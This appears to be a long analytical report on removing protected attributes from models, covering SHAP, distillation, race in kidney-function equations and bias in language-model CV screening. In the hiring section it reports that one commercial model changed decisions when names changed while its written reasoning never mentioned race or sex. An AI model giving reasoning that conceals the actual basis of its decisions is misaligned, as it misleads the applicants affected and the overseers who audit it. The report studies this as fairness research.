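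The proof describes a deliberate deception, which is unlikely when an owner compares two of its own models, but a similar problem can arise by accident. SHAP often combines values from different people's records, which can produce a woman recorded as a "husband". Two models that agree on all real applicants may respond differently to such records, so their attributions may differ.

Correlated features cause a more common problem. Popoola and Sheppard warn that SHAP can divide the credit for a protected attribute between that attribute and its proxies. In the employer's original model, P has no weight, but learning that P = 1 raises an applicant's expected score by 6 points, because 80% of such applicants have S = 1. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations gives P those 6 points when P is added before S and none when it is added after, so P's average credit is +3 for these applicants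 and −3 for applicants with P = 0.

The same version of SHAP assigns P a value of +6 or −6 in the retrained model and zero in the averaged-out model. Both repairs are therefore 3 points from the original. With the version that treats features as unrelated, the distance was 6 for retraining and 0 for averaging out. The owner's choice of software could therefore determine whether averaging out looks more faithful than retraining or equally faithful.

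The error in the explanations may also differ between groups. Popoola and Sheppard report that Begley and colleagues (2020) found SHAP and LIME less accurate and less stable for minority patients. A repair could therefore seem to change the logic for these patients more than it did. If a model has readable coefficients or rules, its owner can avoid these problems by comparing those directly.

### Fitting the new model partly to the old one

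Retraining does not have to ignore the original model. In distillation, the owner trains the new model on a mixture of the recorded labels and the old model's predictions:

target = λ × label + (1 − λ) × old prediction

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary retraining, and setting λ = 0 trains the new model only to imitate the old one. Jiang and colleagues prove that mixing the two objectives gives the most accurate model possible for a given limit on churn, provided that churn means the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities and that the new model is flexible enough.

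In their experiment with 1,000 extra records, they compared distillation with other ways of training a new network. For each method, they took the setting with the lowest churn among those at least as accurate as training from scratch:

| Data set | Churn, training from scratch | Churn, starting from the old weights | Churn, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.3% | None accurate enough | 4.4% |
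| Bank | 10.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Electricity prices | 18.2% | 17.5% | 9.0% |
| Phishing websites | 4.4% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Letter recognition | 23.0% | 23.2% | 16.9% |

Distillation had the lowest churn on all 12 tabular data sets in this test. The researchers could choose the best of nine values of λ, which gave distillation an advantage over training from scratch, but that advantage is probably too small to explain the differences in churn.

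Starting from the old weights helped much less. Of the ten data sets where this method was accurate enough, it lowered churn on seven, often only slightly, and raised it on three. This weakens the argument that an edited network stays faithful simply because its training starts from the original weights. An owner who wants low churn would do better to include the old predictions in the training target.

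#### How the old bias can return

Jiang and colleagues did not delete any features, and the old model's predictions can bring a deleted feature's influence back. If the new model cannot see S, it learns the average target among people with the same remaining features x:

λ × E[Y | x] + (1 − λ) × Σ over s of P(s | x) × m(x, s)

Here m(x, s) is the old model's prediction. If the old model is accurate, the sum equals E[Y | x], so the whole expression is the formula for the retrained model for any λ. For the employer, P still gets a weight of 12. Distillation could reduce the random part of the churn, but it would not stop P from acting as a proxy for S.

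The danger is greater if the owner has corrected the labels. Suppose the employer reviews its past scores and replaces them with 60 + 10 × skill. Ordinary retraining on the corrected scores would give P a weight of zero. If the employer instead sets λ to 0.5 and uses the original model's predictions, the result is

57 + 10 × skill + 6 × P

The corrected labels had removed the gap between the groups, but it returns at 3.6 points. A lower λ would reduce churn further and bring back more of the gap.

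*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) describes a variant in which the new model is trained to match the old one more closely on cases the old one predicted correctly, leaving it freer to correct the old one's mistakes. This is useful if the labels are sound, but if they record biased decisions, the "correct" predictions include those in which the old model repeated the bias.

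A safer approach is to average S out of the old model before using its predictions. If the labels are also free of the bias, P gets no weight, whatever the value of λ. If the labels are biased, the employer has to set λ to zero to keep P's weight at zero, because any weight on the labels lets P stand in for S again.

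## Race in kidney function equations, deleted or refitted

In the United States, the standard equation for estimating kidney function used to multiply the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Some hospitals edited the equation by deleting only the multiplier. The researchers who developed the equation later retrained it by fitting a new version without race. They checked both versions against direct measurements of kidney function, so the comparison does not depend on labels that record past human decisions, as a comparison of hiring models would.

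### The equation and its two repairs

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. A clinic can measure it by injecting a substance such as iohexol and tracking how quickly the kidneys remove it. This is too expensive for routine use, so laboratories estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. High creatinine usually means poor kidney function, but muscle mass, diet and medication also affect creatinine levels.

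An estimate below 60 generally counts as chronic kidney disease. American doctors refer patients with estimates below 30 to a kidney specialist and avoid giving them metformin, a diabetes drug. An overestimate can therefore delay care, and an underestimate can keep a patient from getting a useful drug.

Race entered the calculation through a trial of low-protein diets. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* (Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues, 2022) describes how Black participants in the trial had more creatinine than others at the same measured GFR, so the investigators added a multiplier of 1.18. Researchers suggested that greater muscle mass might explain the difference. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, only 12% of the participants were Black, and study staff assigned race without explicit criteria, though the investigators said in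 2021 that participants had reported their own race.

The CKD-EPI collaboration, a research group, published a more accurate equation in 2009:

estimated GFR = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^a × max(C/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here C is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and a is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. Only one of the two creatinine factors differs from 1, and which one depends on whether C is below or above κ.

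Deletion sets the last factor to 1 for everyone. Black patients then get the estimate that the equation always gave other people of the same age, sex and creatinine level. To refit the equation, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, went back to the original 8,254 participants, of whom 31.5% were Black, and ran the same regression without race:

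estimated GFR = 142 × min(C/κ, 1)^a × max(C/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

In this version a is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.5 gets these estimates:

| | Original | Multiplier deleted | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| If he is Black | 62 | 53 | 56 |
| If he is not | 53 | 53 | 56 |

Either repair takes a Black man with this result below 60. Only refitting changes the estimate for other men.

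### How many people deletion reclassifies

*Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* (Bragg-Gresham, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied the equation with and without the multiplier to 9,682 Black adults from national health surveys. Removing the multiplier lowered the mean estimate from 102.8 to 88.1. (Dividing 102.8 by 1.159 gives 88.7, so the second figure may be a misprint.) The share with an estimate below 60 rose from 5.8% to 10.4%, or about 981,000 more people nationally. Among 786,718 Black patients of the veterans' health system, who are older on average, the share rose from 15.5% to 26.3%.

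Deleting race from the equation also affects people already diagnosed with kidney disease. The NHS's *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* summarises an American study in which 29.1% of Black adults with the disease might be reclassified to a more severe stage.

These figures give the size of the change, but not whether the new estimates are closer to the truth.

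### Accuracy against measured filtration

Inker and colleagues tested the three versions on 4,050 people from 12 other studies, 579 of them Black, all with a measured GFR. In the table, the error is the median of the estimate minus the measured value, so a positive figure means the estimates were too high. P30 is the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

| Version | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | P30, Black | P30, non-Black |
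|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| Refitted | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |

On these new people, the original equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants by about 3 ml/min more than in others. Both repairs reversed the direction of this difference and increased its size to 7.6 ml/min.

Deletion looks better when judged by P30, which rises slightly for Black participants even though their median error nearly doubles in size. The rise could be chance, since the sample is small, but P30 is also more lenient on underestimates than on overestimates. An estimate of 1.35 times the measured value falls outside the 30% band, while one that is too low by the same factor is 74% of the measured value and falls inside it. Lowering everyone's estimate can therefore raise P30 without making the estimates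 better.

Doctors mostly act on the stage of disease, and deletion gave the least accurate staging for Black participants. The original equation put 63.2% of them in the same stage as their measured GFR, compared with 59.2% after deletion and 61.8% after refitting. For non-Black participants, refitting lowered the share staged correctly from 68.5% to 66.7%.

Weighted by group size, overall P30 is about 88.9% for the original equation, 89.1% after deletion and 86.6% after refitting. By this measure, editing the model preserved accuracy better than retraining it. Retraining minimises error only for a population like the one in its training data. The validation data had less than half the training data's share of Black participants, so refitting raised the estimates of many people who had needed no correction.

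### How refitting spreads the error

In the validation data, the race multiplier raised the typical estimate for Black participants by about 10.8 ml/min, from 7.1 too low without it to 3.7 too high with it. Compared with deleting the multiplier, refitting the equation without race raised the typical estimate by about 3.5 ml/min for both Black and non-Black participants. That increase is about a third of the multiplier's effect, close to the share of Black people in the fitting data.

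Averaging race out would give nearly the same result. Weighting the multiplier by the participants' shares by race gives 0.315 × 1.159 + 0.685 × 1 = 1.05 for everyone. The estimate for the 50-year-old man is then 55.9, compared with 56.4 from the refitted equation. The two methods nearly agree because age, sex and creatinine are weak proxies for race.

Inker and colleagues also varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0% to 100%. This changed the error in each group, but not the difference between the groups. The composition of the data therefore determines how the error is split between them. By their figures, about 13% of American adults are Black. If the fitting data had matched that share, I would expect estimates about 5.7 too low for Black patients and 1.9 too high for everyone else, which is much closer to the errors from deletion.

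The refitted equation raises estimates by different amounts at different ages, because age now partly acts as a proxy for race. In the fitting data, Black participants were 53 years old on average, compared with 44 for non-Black participants. For a non-Black man with a creatinine level of 1.5, refitting raises the estimate by about 3% at age 20 and 9% at age 80. In the validation data, Black participants were the younger group, so the age adjustment favoured non-Black participants on average.

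Deleting the race term is more faithful to the original equation than refitting without it. Deletion leaves every non-Black patient's estimate unchanged and keeps Black patients' estimates in the same order, but all of the resulting error is in Black patients' estimates.

### Conflicting evidence on deletion

Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, collected studies that compared estimates for Black adults with measured GFR. Eleven tested the 2009 equation with and without its race adjustment. By the reviewers' count, removing the adjustment reduced bias in ten of them. Eight of the 11 took place outside the United States. These are some of the results, with errors again as estimate minus measurement:

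| Participants | Error with race | Error without | P30 with race | P30 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo and Ivory Coast, with and without kidney disease | +13.3 | 0.0 | 64.6% | 77.7% |
| United Kingdom, hospital patients | +20.0 | +7.0 | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| South Africa, people with HIV | +26.7 | +10.2 | 41.2% | 62.9% |
| Brazil, kidney patients | +3.2 | −0.5 | 67.2% | 75.4% |
| United States, people with HIV | +9.1 | −3.9 | 78.4% | 86.3% |
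| United States, people without HIV | +5.1 | −8.2 | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| United States, the equation's original data | 0.0 | −4.0 | not reported | not reported |

Outside the United States, the case against the multiplier is strong. In the Congolese and Ivorian study, the largest of the foreign studies, the error disappeared when the multiplier was removed. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues also cite a study of Black Europeans that found a creatinine difference of only 8%, about half the difference built into the multiplier. The multiplier is based on Americans who took part in certain studies and should not have been applied to Black people everywhere.

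Some of the improvement is a coincidence, as the reviewers warn. People who are very ill often have little muscle and low creatinine, so the equation overestimates their kidney function whatever their race. Deleting the multiplier lowers the estimate, which happens to offset this overestimate. In the British and South African rows, the estimates were still well above the measurements after the deletion.

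The American results are much less favourable to deletion than the count of ten suggests. The reviewers counted one study as an improvement, but it mixed people with and without HIV, and among those without HIV the error grew from 5.1 too high to 8.2 too low. In the equation's original data, removing the adjustment made the bias worse. In the remaining American study, Zelnick and colleagues (2021) found that deletion helped, but they looked only at patients with a low measured GFR.

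#### Choosing patients by the measured rate

Suppose 100 people have an estimated kidney filtration rate of 50. Half have a true rate of 40 and half have 60, so the estimate is right on average. A researcher who studies only people with a measured rate below 45 will find that the estimates are 10 too high, and one who studies only people above 45 will find that they are 10 too low. Both errors come from selecting patients by their measured rate.

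Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates*, showed this effect in the cohort that Zelnick and colleagues had used. They grouped 1,422 participants in two ways and compared the original equation's average estimates with the measurements:

| Group | Error, Black | Error, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate below 45 | +4.0 | +3.2 |
| Measured rate 45 or above | −5.2 | −7.2 |
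| Estimated rate below 45 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Estimated rate 45 or above | −0.3 | −3.5 |

Among people with a low measured rate, the estimates were too high by similar amounts for both races, so the race multiplier cannot be the main cause. Among Black participants with a low estimate, the original equation was almost unbiased, with an average estimate of 33.5 and an average measured rate of 34.2. Dividing by the multiplier, 1.159, would lower the average estimate to 28.9, more than 5 below the average measured rate.

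Grouping people by their measured rate is still a reasonable way to identify who is harmed, since a patient with failing kidneys suffers if the estimate is too high. But that harm is an argument for better estimates for everyone. The same research group's *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (2021) found that omitting race from creatinine-based estimates caused systematic misclassification, even after the researchers accounted for many other influences on creatinine.

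The evidence indicates that deleting race from the equations makes kidney function estimates too low on average for Black patients in the United States, but mostly makes estimates more accurate for Black people in Africa and Europe.

### Why the United States refitted

In July 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. In September 2021, the task force recommended that all American laboratories adopt the refitted equation immediately. UCSF, whose faculty co-chaired the task force, credits medical students, residents and faculty with starting the movement behind the change.

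Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues list six things that the task force weighed:

- whether laboratories had standardised tests
- how easily they could adopt the equation
- how diverse the people behind it were
- how well it matched measured GFR
- what it would do to care and research
- whether it put patients first

One argument against any race term is that it makes doctors put each patient in one of two groups. Rungkitwattanakul and colleagues describe a 45-year-old man with a creatinine level of 2.5 and one Black and one White parent. The 2009 equation estimates his kidney function at about 34 if his doctor counts him as Black and just under 30 if not, and only the lower figure leads to a referral.

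That argument supports removing race, but it does not favor either deletion or refitting. Inker and colleagues, four of whom sat on the task force, warn that deletion could cause large errors for some Black patients. They suggest that refitting may be fairer because it averages the observed differences over everyone. I find this a persuasive reason to share the error, but refitting does not reduce the gap between the groups. It halves the underestimate for Black patients by overestimating kidney function in everyone else.

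This overestimate is the critics' main objection. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) argues that the original equation led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR, and cites a projection that the refitted equation would remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults. Inker and colleagues' own projection, from older survey data, implies a net fall of about 3.2 million, alongside 0.6 million more Black adults with the diagnosis. The size of the change is uncertain, but many who lose the diagnosis probably have a measured GFR below 60, because the refitted equation overestimates GFR in non-Black adults by about 4.

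Williams's claim of equal treatment holds for the data used to fit the original equation. It holds less well for the validation data, where the equation overestimated kidney function by more for Black participants than for others, making it less accurate for them and more likely to delay their diagnosis.

European laboratories deleted the race multiplier instead of refitting the equation. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black patients. Deletion suits Europe better because a smaller share of its patients is Black and the multiplier fitted those patients poorly. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026) found that, in an English cohort with moderate kidney disease, deletion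 did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people. The refitted creatinine equation was less accurate for them than for white people.

### Predicting later illness

A more accurate estimate should also better predict who will fall ill. Emrich, Pickering and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, tested this on 9,308 Americans in a blood-pressure trial, all aged 50 or over and at high risk of heart disease. About 30% were Black. Over three years, 559 had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious cardiovascular event.

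Replacing the 2009 equation with the refitted one changed the kidney stage of 19.2% of participants, although the mean estimate rose by only 0.7. The change moved 7.0% of participants to a more severe stage and 12.2% to a less severe one.

| | Moved to a more severe stage | Moved to a less severe stage |
|---|---|---|
| People with a later event (559) | 26 (4.7%) | 79 (14.1%) |
| People without one (8,749) | 630 (7.2%) | 1,054 (12.0%) |

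The refitted equation moved people who later had a cardiovascular event to less severe stages more often than to more severe ones, whereas a better equation would do the opposite. It also moved people without an event to more severe stages more often than people with one. But adding any of the kidney function estimates to the other known risk factors barely improved the predictions, so the harm is small. The trial excluded people with diabetes and counted cardiovascular events, not kidney failure. It cannot show whether patients get better care under the new equation, and it did not test deleting the race term without refitting.

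### A better measurement

Race improved the estimate only because creatinine is an imperfect measure of kidney function. Cystatin C, a protein that all cells with a nucleus produce at a steady rate, is less affected by whatever makes creatinine differ between racial groups. When Inker's group fitted an equation using both substances in 2012, the race multiplier fell from 1.159 to 1.080.

A smaller multiplier makes race cheaper to remove. The cost in squared error grows with the square of the attribute's weight, and because the equation multiplies its factors, the weights here are logarithms: 0.148 for creatinine alone and 0.077 for both substances. For the same mix of patients, removing race should therefore add only about a quarter as much squared error. The validation results fit this:

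| Version | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | P30, Black | P30, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Both, with race | +2.5 | +0.6 | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Both, multiplier deleted | −3.4 | +0.6 | 90.8% | 92.4% |
| Both, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| Cystatin C alone, never used race | +0.1 | −0.7 | 84.6% | 88.9% |

The refitted equation with both substances has a higher P30 for each group than the old creatinine equation had with race. It also hardly changes the estimated share of people with kidney disease, which falls from 14.3% to 13.9% among Black adults and from 11.7% to 11.0% among others.

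Refitting with both substances still leaves a gap of 3.0 between the groups' errors, and it lowers P30 for non-Black patients by 1.6 points compared with keeping race. Using cystatin C alone almost eliminates the gap but produces more large errors. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) pooled several studies and found the same pattern. Equations with cystatin C alone had average errors below 1 ml/min and a P30 of about 85% in both groups.

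Cystatin C has its own weaknesses, since body weight, thyroid function and steroid drugs affect it. The test also costs more than a creatinine test, and many laboratories do not offer it.

Other model owners can look for a similar replacement when a flagged feature mainly corrects for a poor measurement elsewhere in the model. They need the better measurement for enough past cases to refit the model and a trustworthy outcome to check it against, both of which kidney researchers had. A lender that uses sex or postcode to compensate for sparse income records could try collecting better income data, but its repayment records would still leave out rejected applicants.

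## Language models, where there is no column to delete

A company that screens CVs with a large language model has no sex column to delete. The model processes the whole document, and a name, a college, a club or a turn of phrase can reveal an applicant's sex or race. Amazon's recruiting tool had the same problem, but Amazon had built it and could have retrained it. A company that uses a general-purpose model usually cannot retrain it from scratch. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of text and costs far more than an employer could justify, and nobody can pick out every passage that links names to jobs.

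The company can instead redact the CVs, instruct the model to ignore race and sex, or change the numbers that the model computes while processing each CV. None of these options changes the trained weights. The last option requires access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models rarely give.

### Redacting the input

Redaction is the nearest equivalent to deleting a column, but software first has to find the text to delete. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV-sorting tool in use, tested this step on 300 CVs. The tool removed every e-mail address, 96.6% of surnames and 87.9% of phone numbers. It reached the surname figure only after a repair. Before that, a middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace", stopped it from detecting any name.

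The names that the tool missed had little effect on the score. Swapping a name for one associated with another sex or ethnic group moved the score by about 0.6 points out of 100, roughly as much as changing the phone number. Masking affiliations, which the tool deliberately leaves in, moved it about twice as much. The institutions in these CVs were invented, so real, prestigious ones would probably have a larger effect.

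Language models can also infer what the redaction removed. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants without names, which differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested recovered ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. The models inferred gender by combining weak clues. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one model scored 0.47 from languages alone, rising to 0.77 with activities added, then 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

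Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, but if a company redacts them too, the rest of the CV may still reveal it. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine models on 620 CVs that all listed English as the only language. The models identified the intended ethnic background from the remaining text 76% of the time on average. They always succeeded when the clues were explicit, and with the faintest clues their success rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

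It is less clear how much these inferences affect decisions. Tan and colleagues compared how often each group's CVs received the top score for a job. Averaged over 18 models, the highest and lowest group rates differed by six or seven percentage points, and CVs with Chinese or Caucasian male markers tended to do best. Chen and Xiao found differences of less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Both results could be correct, since a tiny difference in scores can decide which CVs share the top score. Chen and Xiao also had only 20 basic CVs, too few to measure top scores precisely.

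The design of the test also matters. When forced to choose between two CVs in Chen and Xiao's test, the models seemed to pick minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones. That gap disappeared once the models could declare a tie. They had mostly been picking whichever CV came first.

### Telling the model to ignore race and sex

An instruction not to discriminate requires no retraining and can be used with any model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. They took 111 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the applicant.

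With only this basic task, the instructions seemed to work. The average gap between Black and White interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When Karvonen and Marks added a description of the employer, such as text from Meta's careers page, the gap in one model rose to almost 12 points in favour of Black applicants. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

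Part of the change in the open-weight models may come from stricter selection. They accepted 86% to 95% of applicants on the basic task, which leaves little room for a gap, but 40% to 83% with the company text.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. Their written reasoning did not reveal that names affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

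Instructions can also change decisions that have nothing to do with race. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two much smaller models on invented university applications. One, Gemma 2B, admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names. Telling it not to discriminate raised the paper's measure of racial disparity by 45% and lowered the model's admission rate by 25 percentage points. Adding a sentence that rejected affirmative action made it turn down every applicant, which closed the gap but made the model useless for admissions.

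#### How far the answers move

With a language model, an owner can observe what the original would have decided without the attribute, by running it on a redacted version of the same case. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, did this for 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as loans and promotions. They varied the person's race and gender and measured how far the log-odds of "yes" moved from the redacted answer:

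| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A shift of 3.85 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%. The instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups, but every instruction moved individual answers further from the redacted ones. Some of that distance probably comes from the instructions themselves, since telling both models to ignore race and gender also made them more likely to answer yes. But the cause doesn't matter to an owner who wants to preserve the original decisions.

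Sending a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of the model worked better. When Christian and Mazor gave the copy's answer to the original model, the original usually adopted it. Its answers were then closer to those for redacted prompts than when it had no instruction, and they no longer differed significantly between groups. A company that can redact the prompt could use the copy's answer directly, but the copy can still infer race or sex from whatever remains.

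### Removing a direction from the activations

Each layer of a language model represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that a concept such as sex often corresponds to a direction in this space, so moving a point along that direction makes the model treat the text as if it were about a man rather than a woman.

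Karvonen and Marks remove the influence of race as follows, and do the same for sex:

1. Run the model on invented texts about Black and White people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
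4. While the model reads a CV, replace every activation v, in every layer, with v′.

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

The dot product v · u measures how far v lies along u. After the edit, every activation lies at the midpoint b along u.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with equal standard deviations, and the group averages were (3, 4) and (0, 0). The difference has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 5 and 0 along u, so the midpoint b is 2.5. An applicant at (4, 2) lies at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 along u, which is 1.5 beyond the midpoint. The edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves the applicant to (3.1, 0.8). An otherwise identical applicant from the other group starts five units further back along u, at (1, −2), and also moves to (3.1, 0.8), so the later layers receive the same values for both applicants.

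The edit is like averaging out, because it gives everyone the same neutral value and involves no retraining that could give proxies more weight. But it also weakens anything else that lies partly along u. If the later layers get an applicant's experience from the first number, a difference of 1 in experience shrinks to 0.64.

### Hiring decisions after the edit

The table shows the results with Meta's company text, averaged over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours Black applicants. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects.

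| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 |

The edit nearly closed the racial gap in all four models. The largest gap between men and women, 6.8 points in Mistral, fell to 2.4. Results for individual instructions varied more, and under one, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

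The edit also worked when a college, instead of a name, hinted at the candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group from a historically Black college or from a mostly White one to anonymous CVs. Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points before the edit and those from the mostly White ones by 2.1 points after it. The direction came from texts that indicated race in other ways, so it seems to capture more than names.

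The interview rates are less reassuring. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in these rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. The model accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and 67% of both groups after it. If the edit had removed only the influence of race, I would expect a common rate between 48% and 59%.

At least 13.5% of its decisions must therefore have changed. In a network with many layers, the output at the midpoint need not lie between the outputs for the two groups. An employer would at least have to reset how selective the model is. The researchers do not report how many individual decisions changed. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, so the test cannot show whether the new decisions were better.

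### An edited classifier, retrained

In an earlier experiment, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024, *Sparse Feature Circuits*) combined an edit with retraining, though on a tiny language model, Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million weights. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

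To find what the classifier relied on, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature represents from the words that activate it. The researchers inspected the 67 features that mattered most and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as one that responds to female-related words. They then retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, without changing the language model.

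The test set for each version had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Edited | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Edited, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
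| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edit alone removed most of the reliance on gender, and retraining recovered the accuracy lost in the edit. Together they matched the overall accuracy of training on balanced data and came within three points of its accuracy on the worst group. A model owner with enough examples of male nurses and female professors could train on those and skip the inspection, so the edit is most useful when such examples are missing.

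Retraining on biased data did not bring gender back, although one might have expected it to, given how proxies take over in a retrained model. Here profession predicted the labels perfectly, so the classifier could fit them without gender. If the labels had favoured men over equally qualified women, retraining would probably have strengthened any remaining trace of gender. Such traces may well have remained, because the autoencoders did not capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations.

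### Transfer, recovery and side effects

Later work has tested whether edits to activations still work under new conditions. The directions Karvonen and Marks found using invented texts also worked on real CVs and across employers. Nguyen and Tan had less success with Gemma 2B. They searched for a set of 500 dimensions that encodes race and replaced each applicant's values in those dimensions with the average. This reduced their measure of disparity by 58% for admissions, and dimensions learned from admissions also worked for hiring. But when they presented the same application as a bulleted list, the edit cut the admission rate from 41% to about 4%.

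The difference may come from where the edits were made. Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the last word of the prompt, using dimensions fitted to one wording, while Karvonen and Marks changed every layer at every word. Each model also needs its own direction, and sometimes its own form of edit. Setting the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

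Even a successful edit can leave the attribute recoverable. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that linear methods protect only against linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict an attribute from the activations. Suppose one group's activations lie close to the average and the other's lie far from it on both sides. The two groups have the same average, but distance from that average still reveals the group.

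Even a linear probe may still detect race after Karvonen and Marks's edit. Dividing by the standard deviations tilts u away from the exact difference between the group averages, so the averages may still differ after the edit. However, they aimed to change the model's decisions, and a model can contain information about race without using it.

Some methods remove more of the information about an attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that the attribute becomes harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions, until probes do little better than guessing. Simai and colleagues instead train a network to produce activations that are independent of gender but still let a second network reconstruct the original activations when also given the gender. They prove that if both conditions hold exactly, no probe can recover gender and no other information is lost.

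The proof assumes that gender is independent of all the information the edit should preserve. But most nurses are women, so an edit that preserves information about a person's profession also preserves some information about their gender. The owner of a language model therefore faces the same choice as a lender with a useful proxy.

Removing a direction can also damage legitimate uses of the attribute. For example, a model should know that "waitress" refers to a woman, but it should not assume that a nurse is one. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), two standard methods greatly reduced a model's reliance on both factual gender information and stereotypes, while a method designed to protect the factual information reduced only the reliance on stereotypes. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing a targeted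 bias can worsen others, so an employer who edits race out of a model should also test it for age and disability bias.

None of these experiments compared editing the activations with fine-tuning, or training the whole language model further on new examples. Marks and colleagues retrained only the linear classifier on top of the language model. Karvonen and Marks suggest that fine-tuning might eventually remove some of the bias they found, but they did not test this.

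## When retraining is the better choice

An employer that screens CVs with a general-purpose language model usually has to edit the model because it cannot retrain it. Owners of smaller models can often do either, and their choice depends on what data they hold, how much of the old logic is worth keeping, how well the remaining features predict the protected attribute, and what the law lets them do with that attribute.

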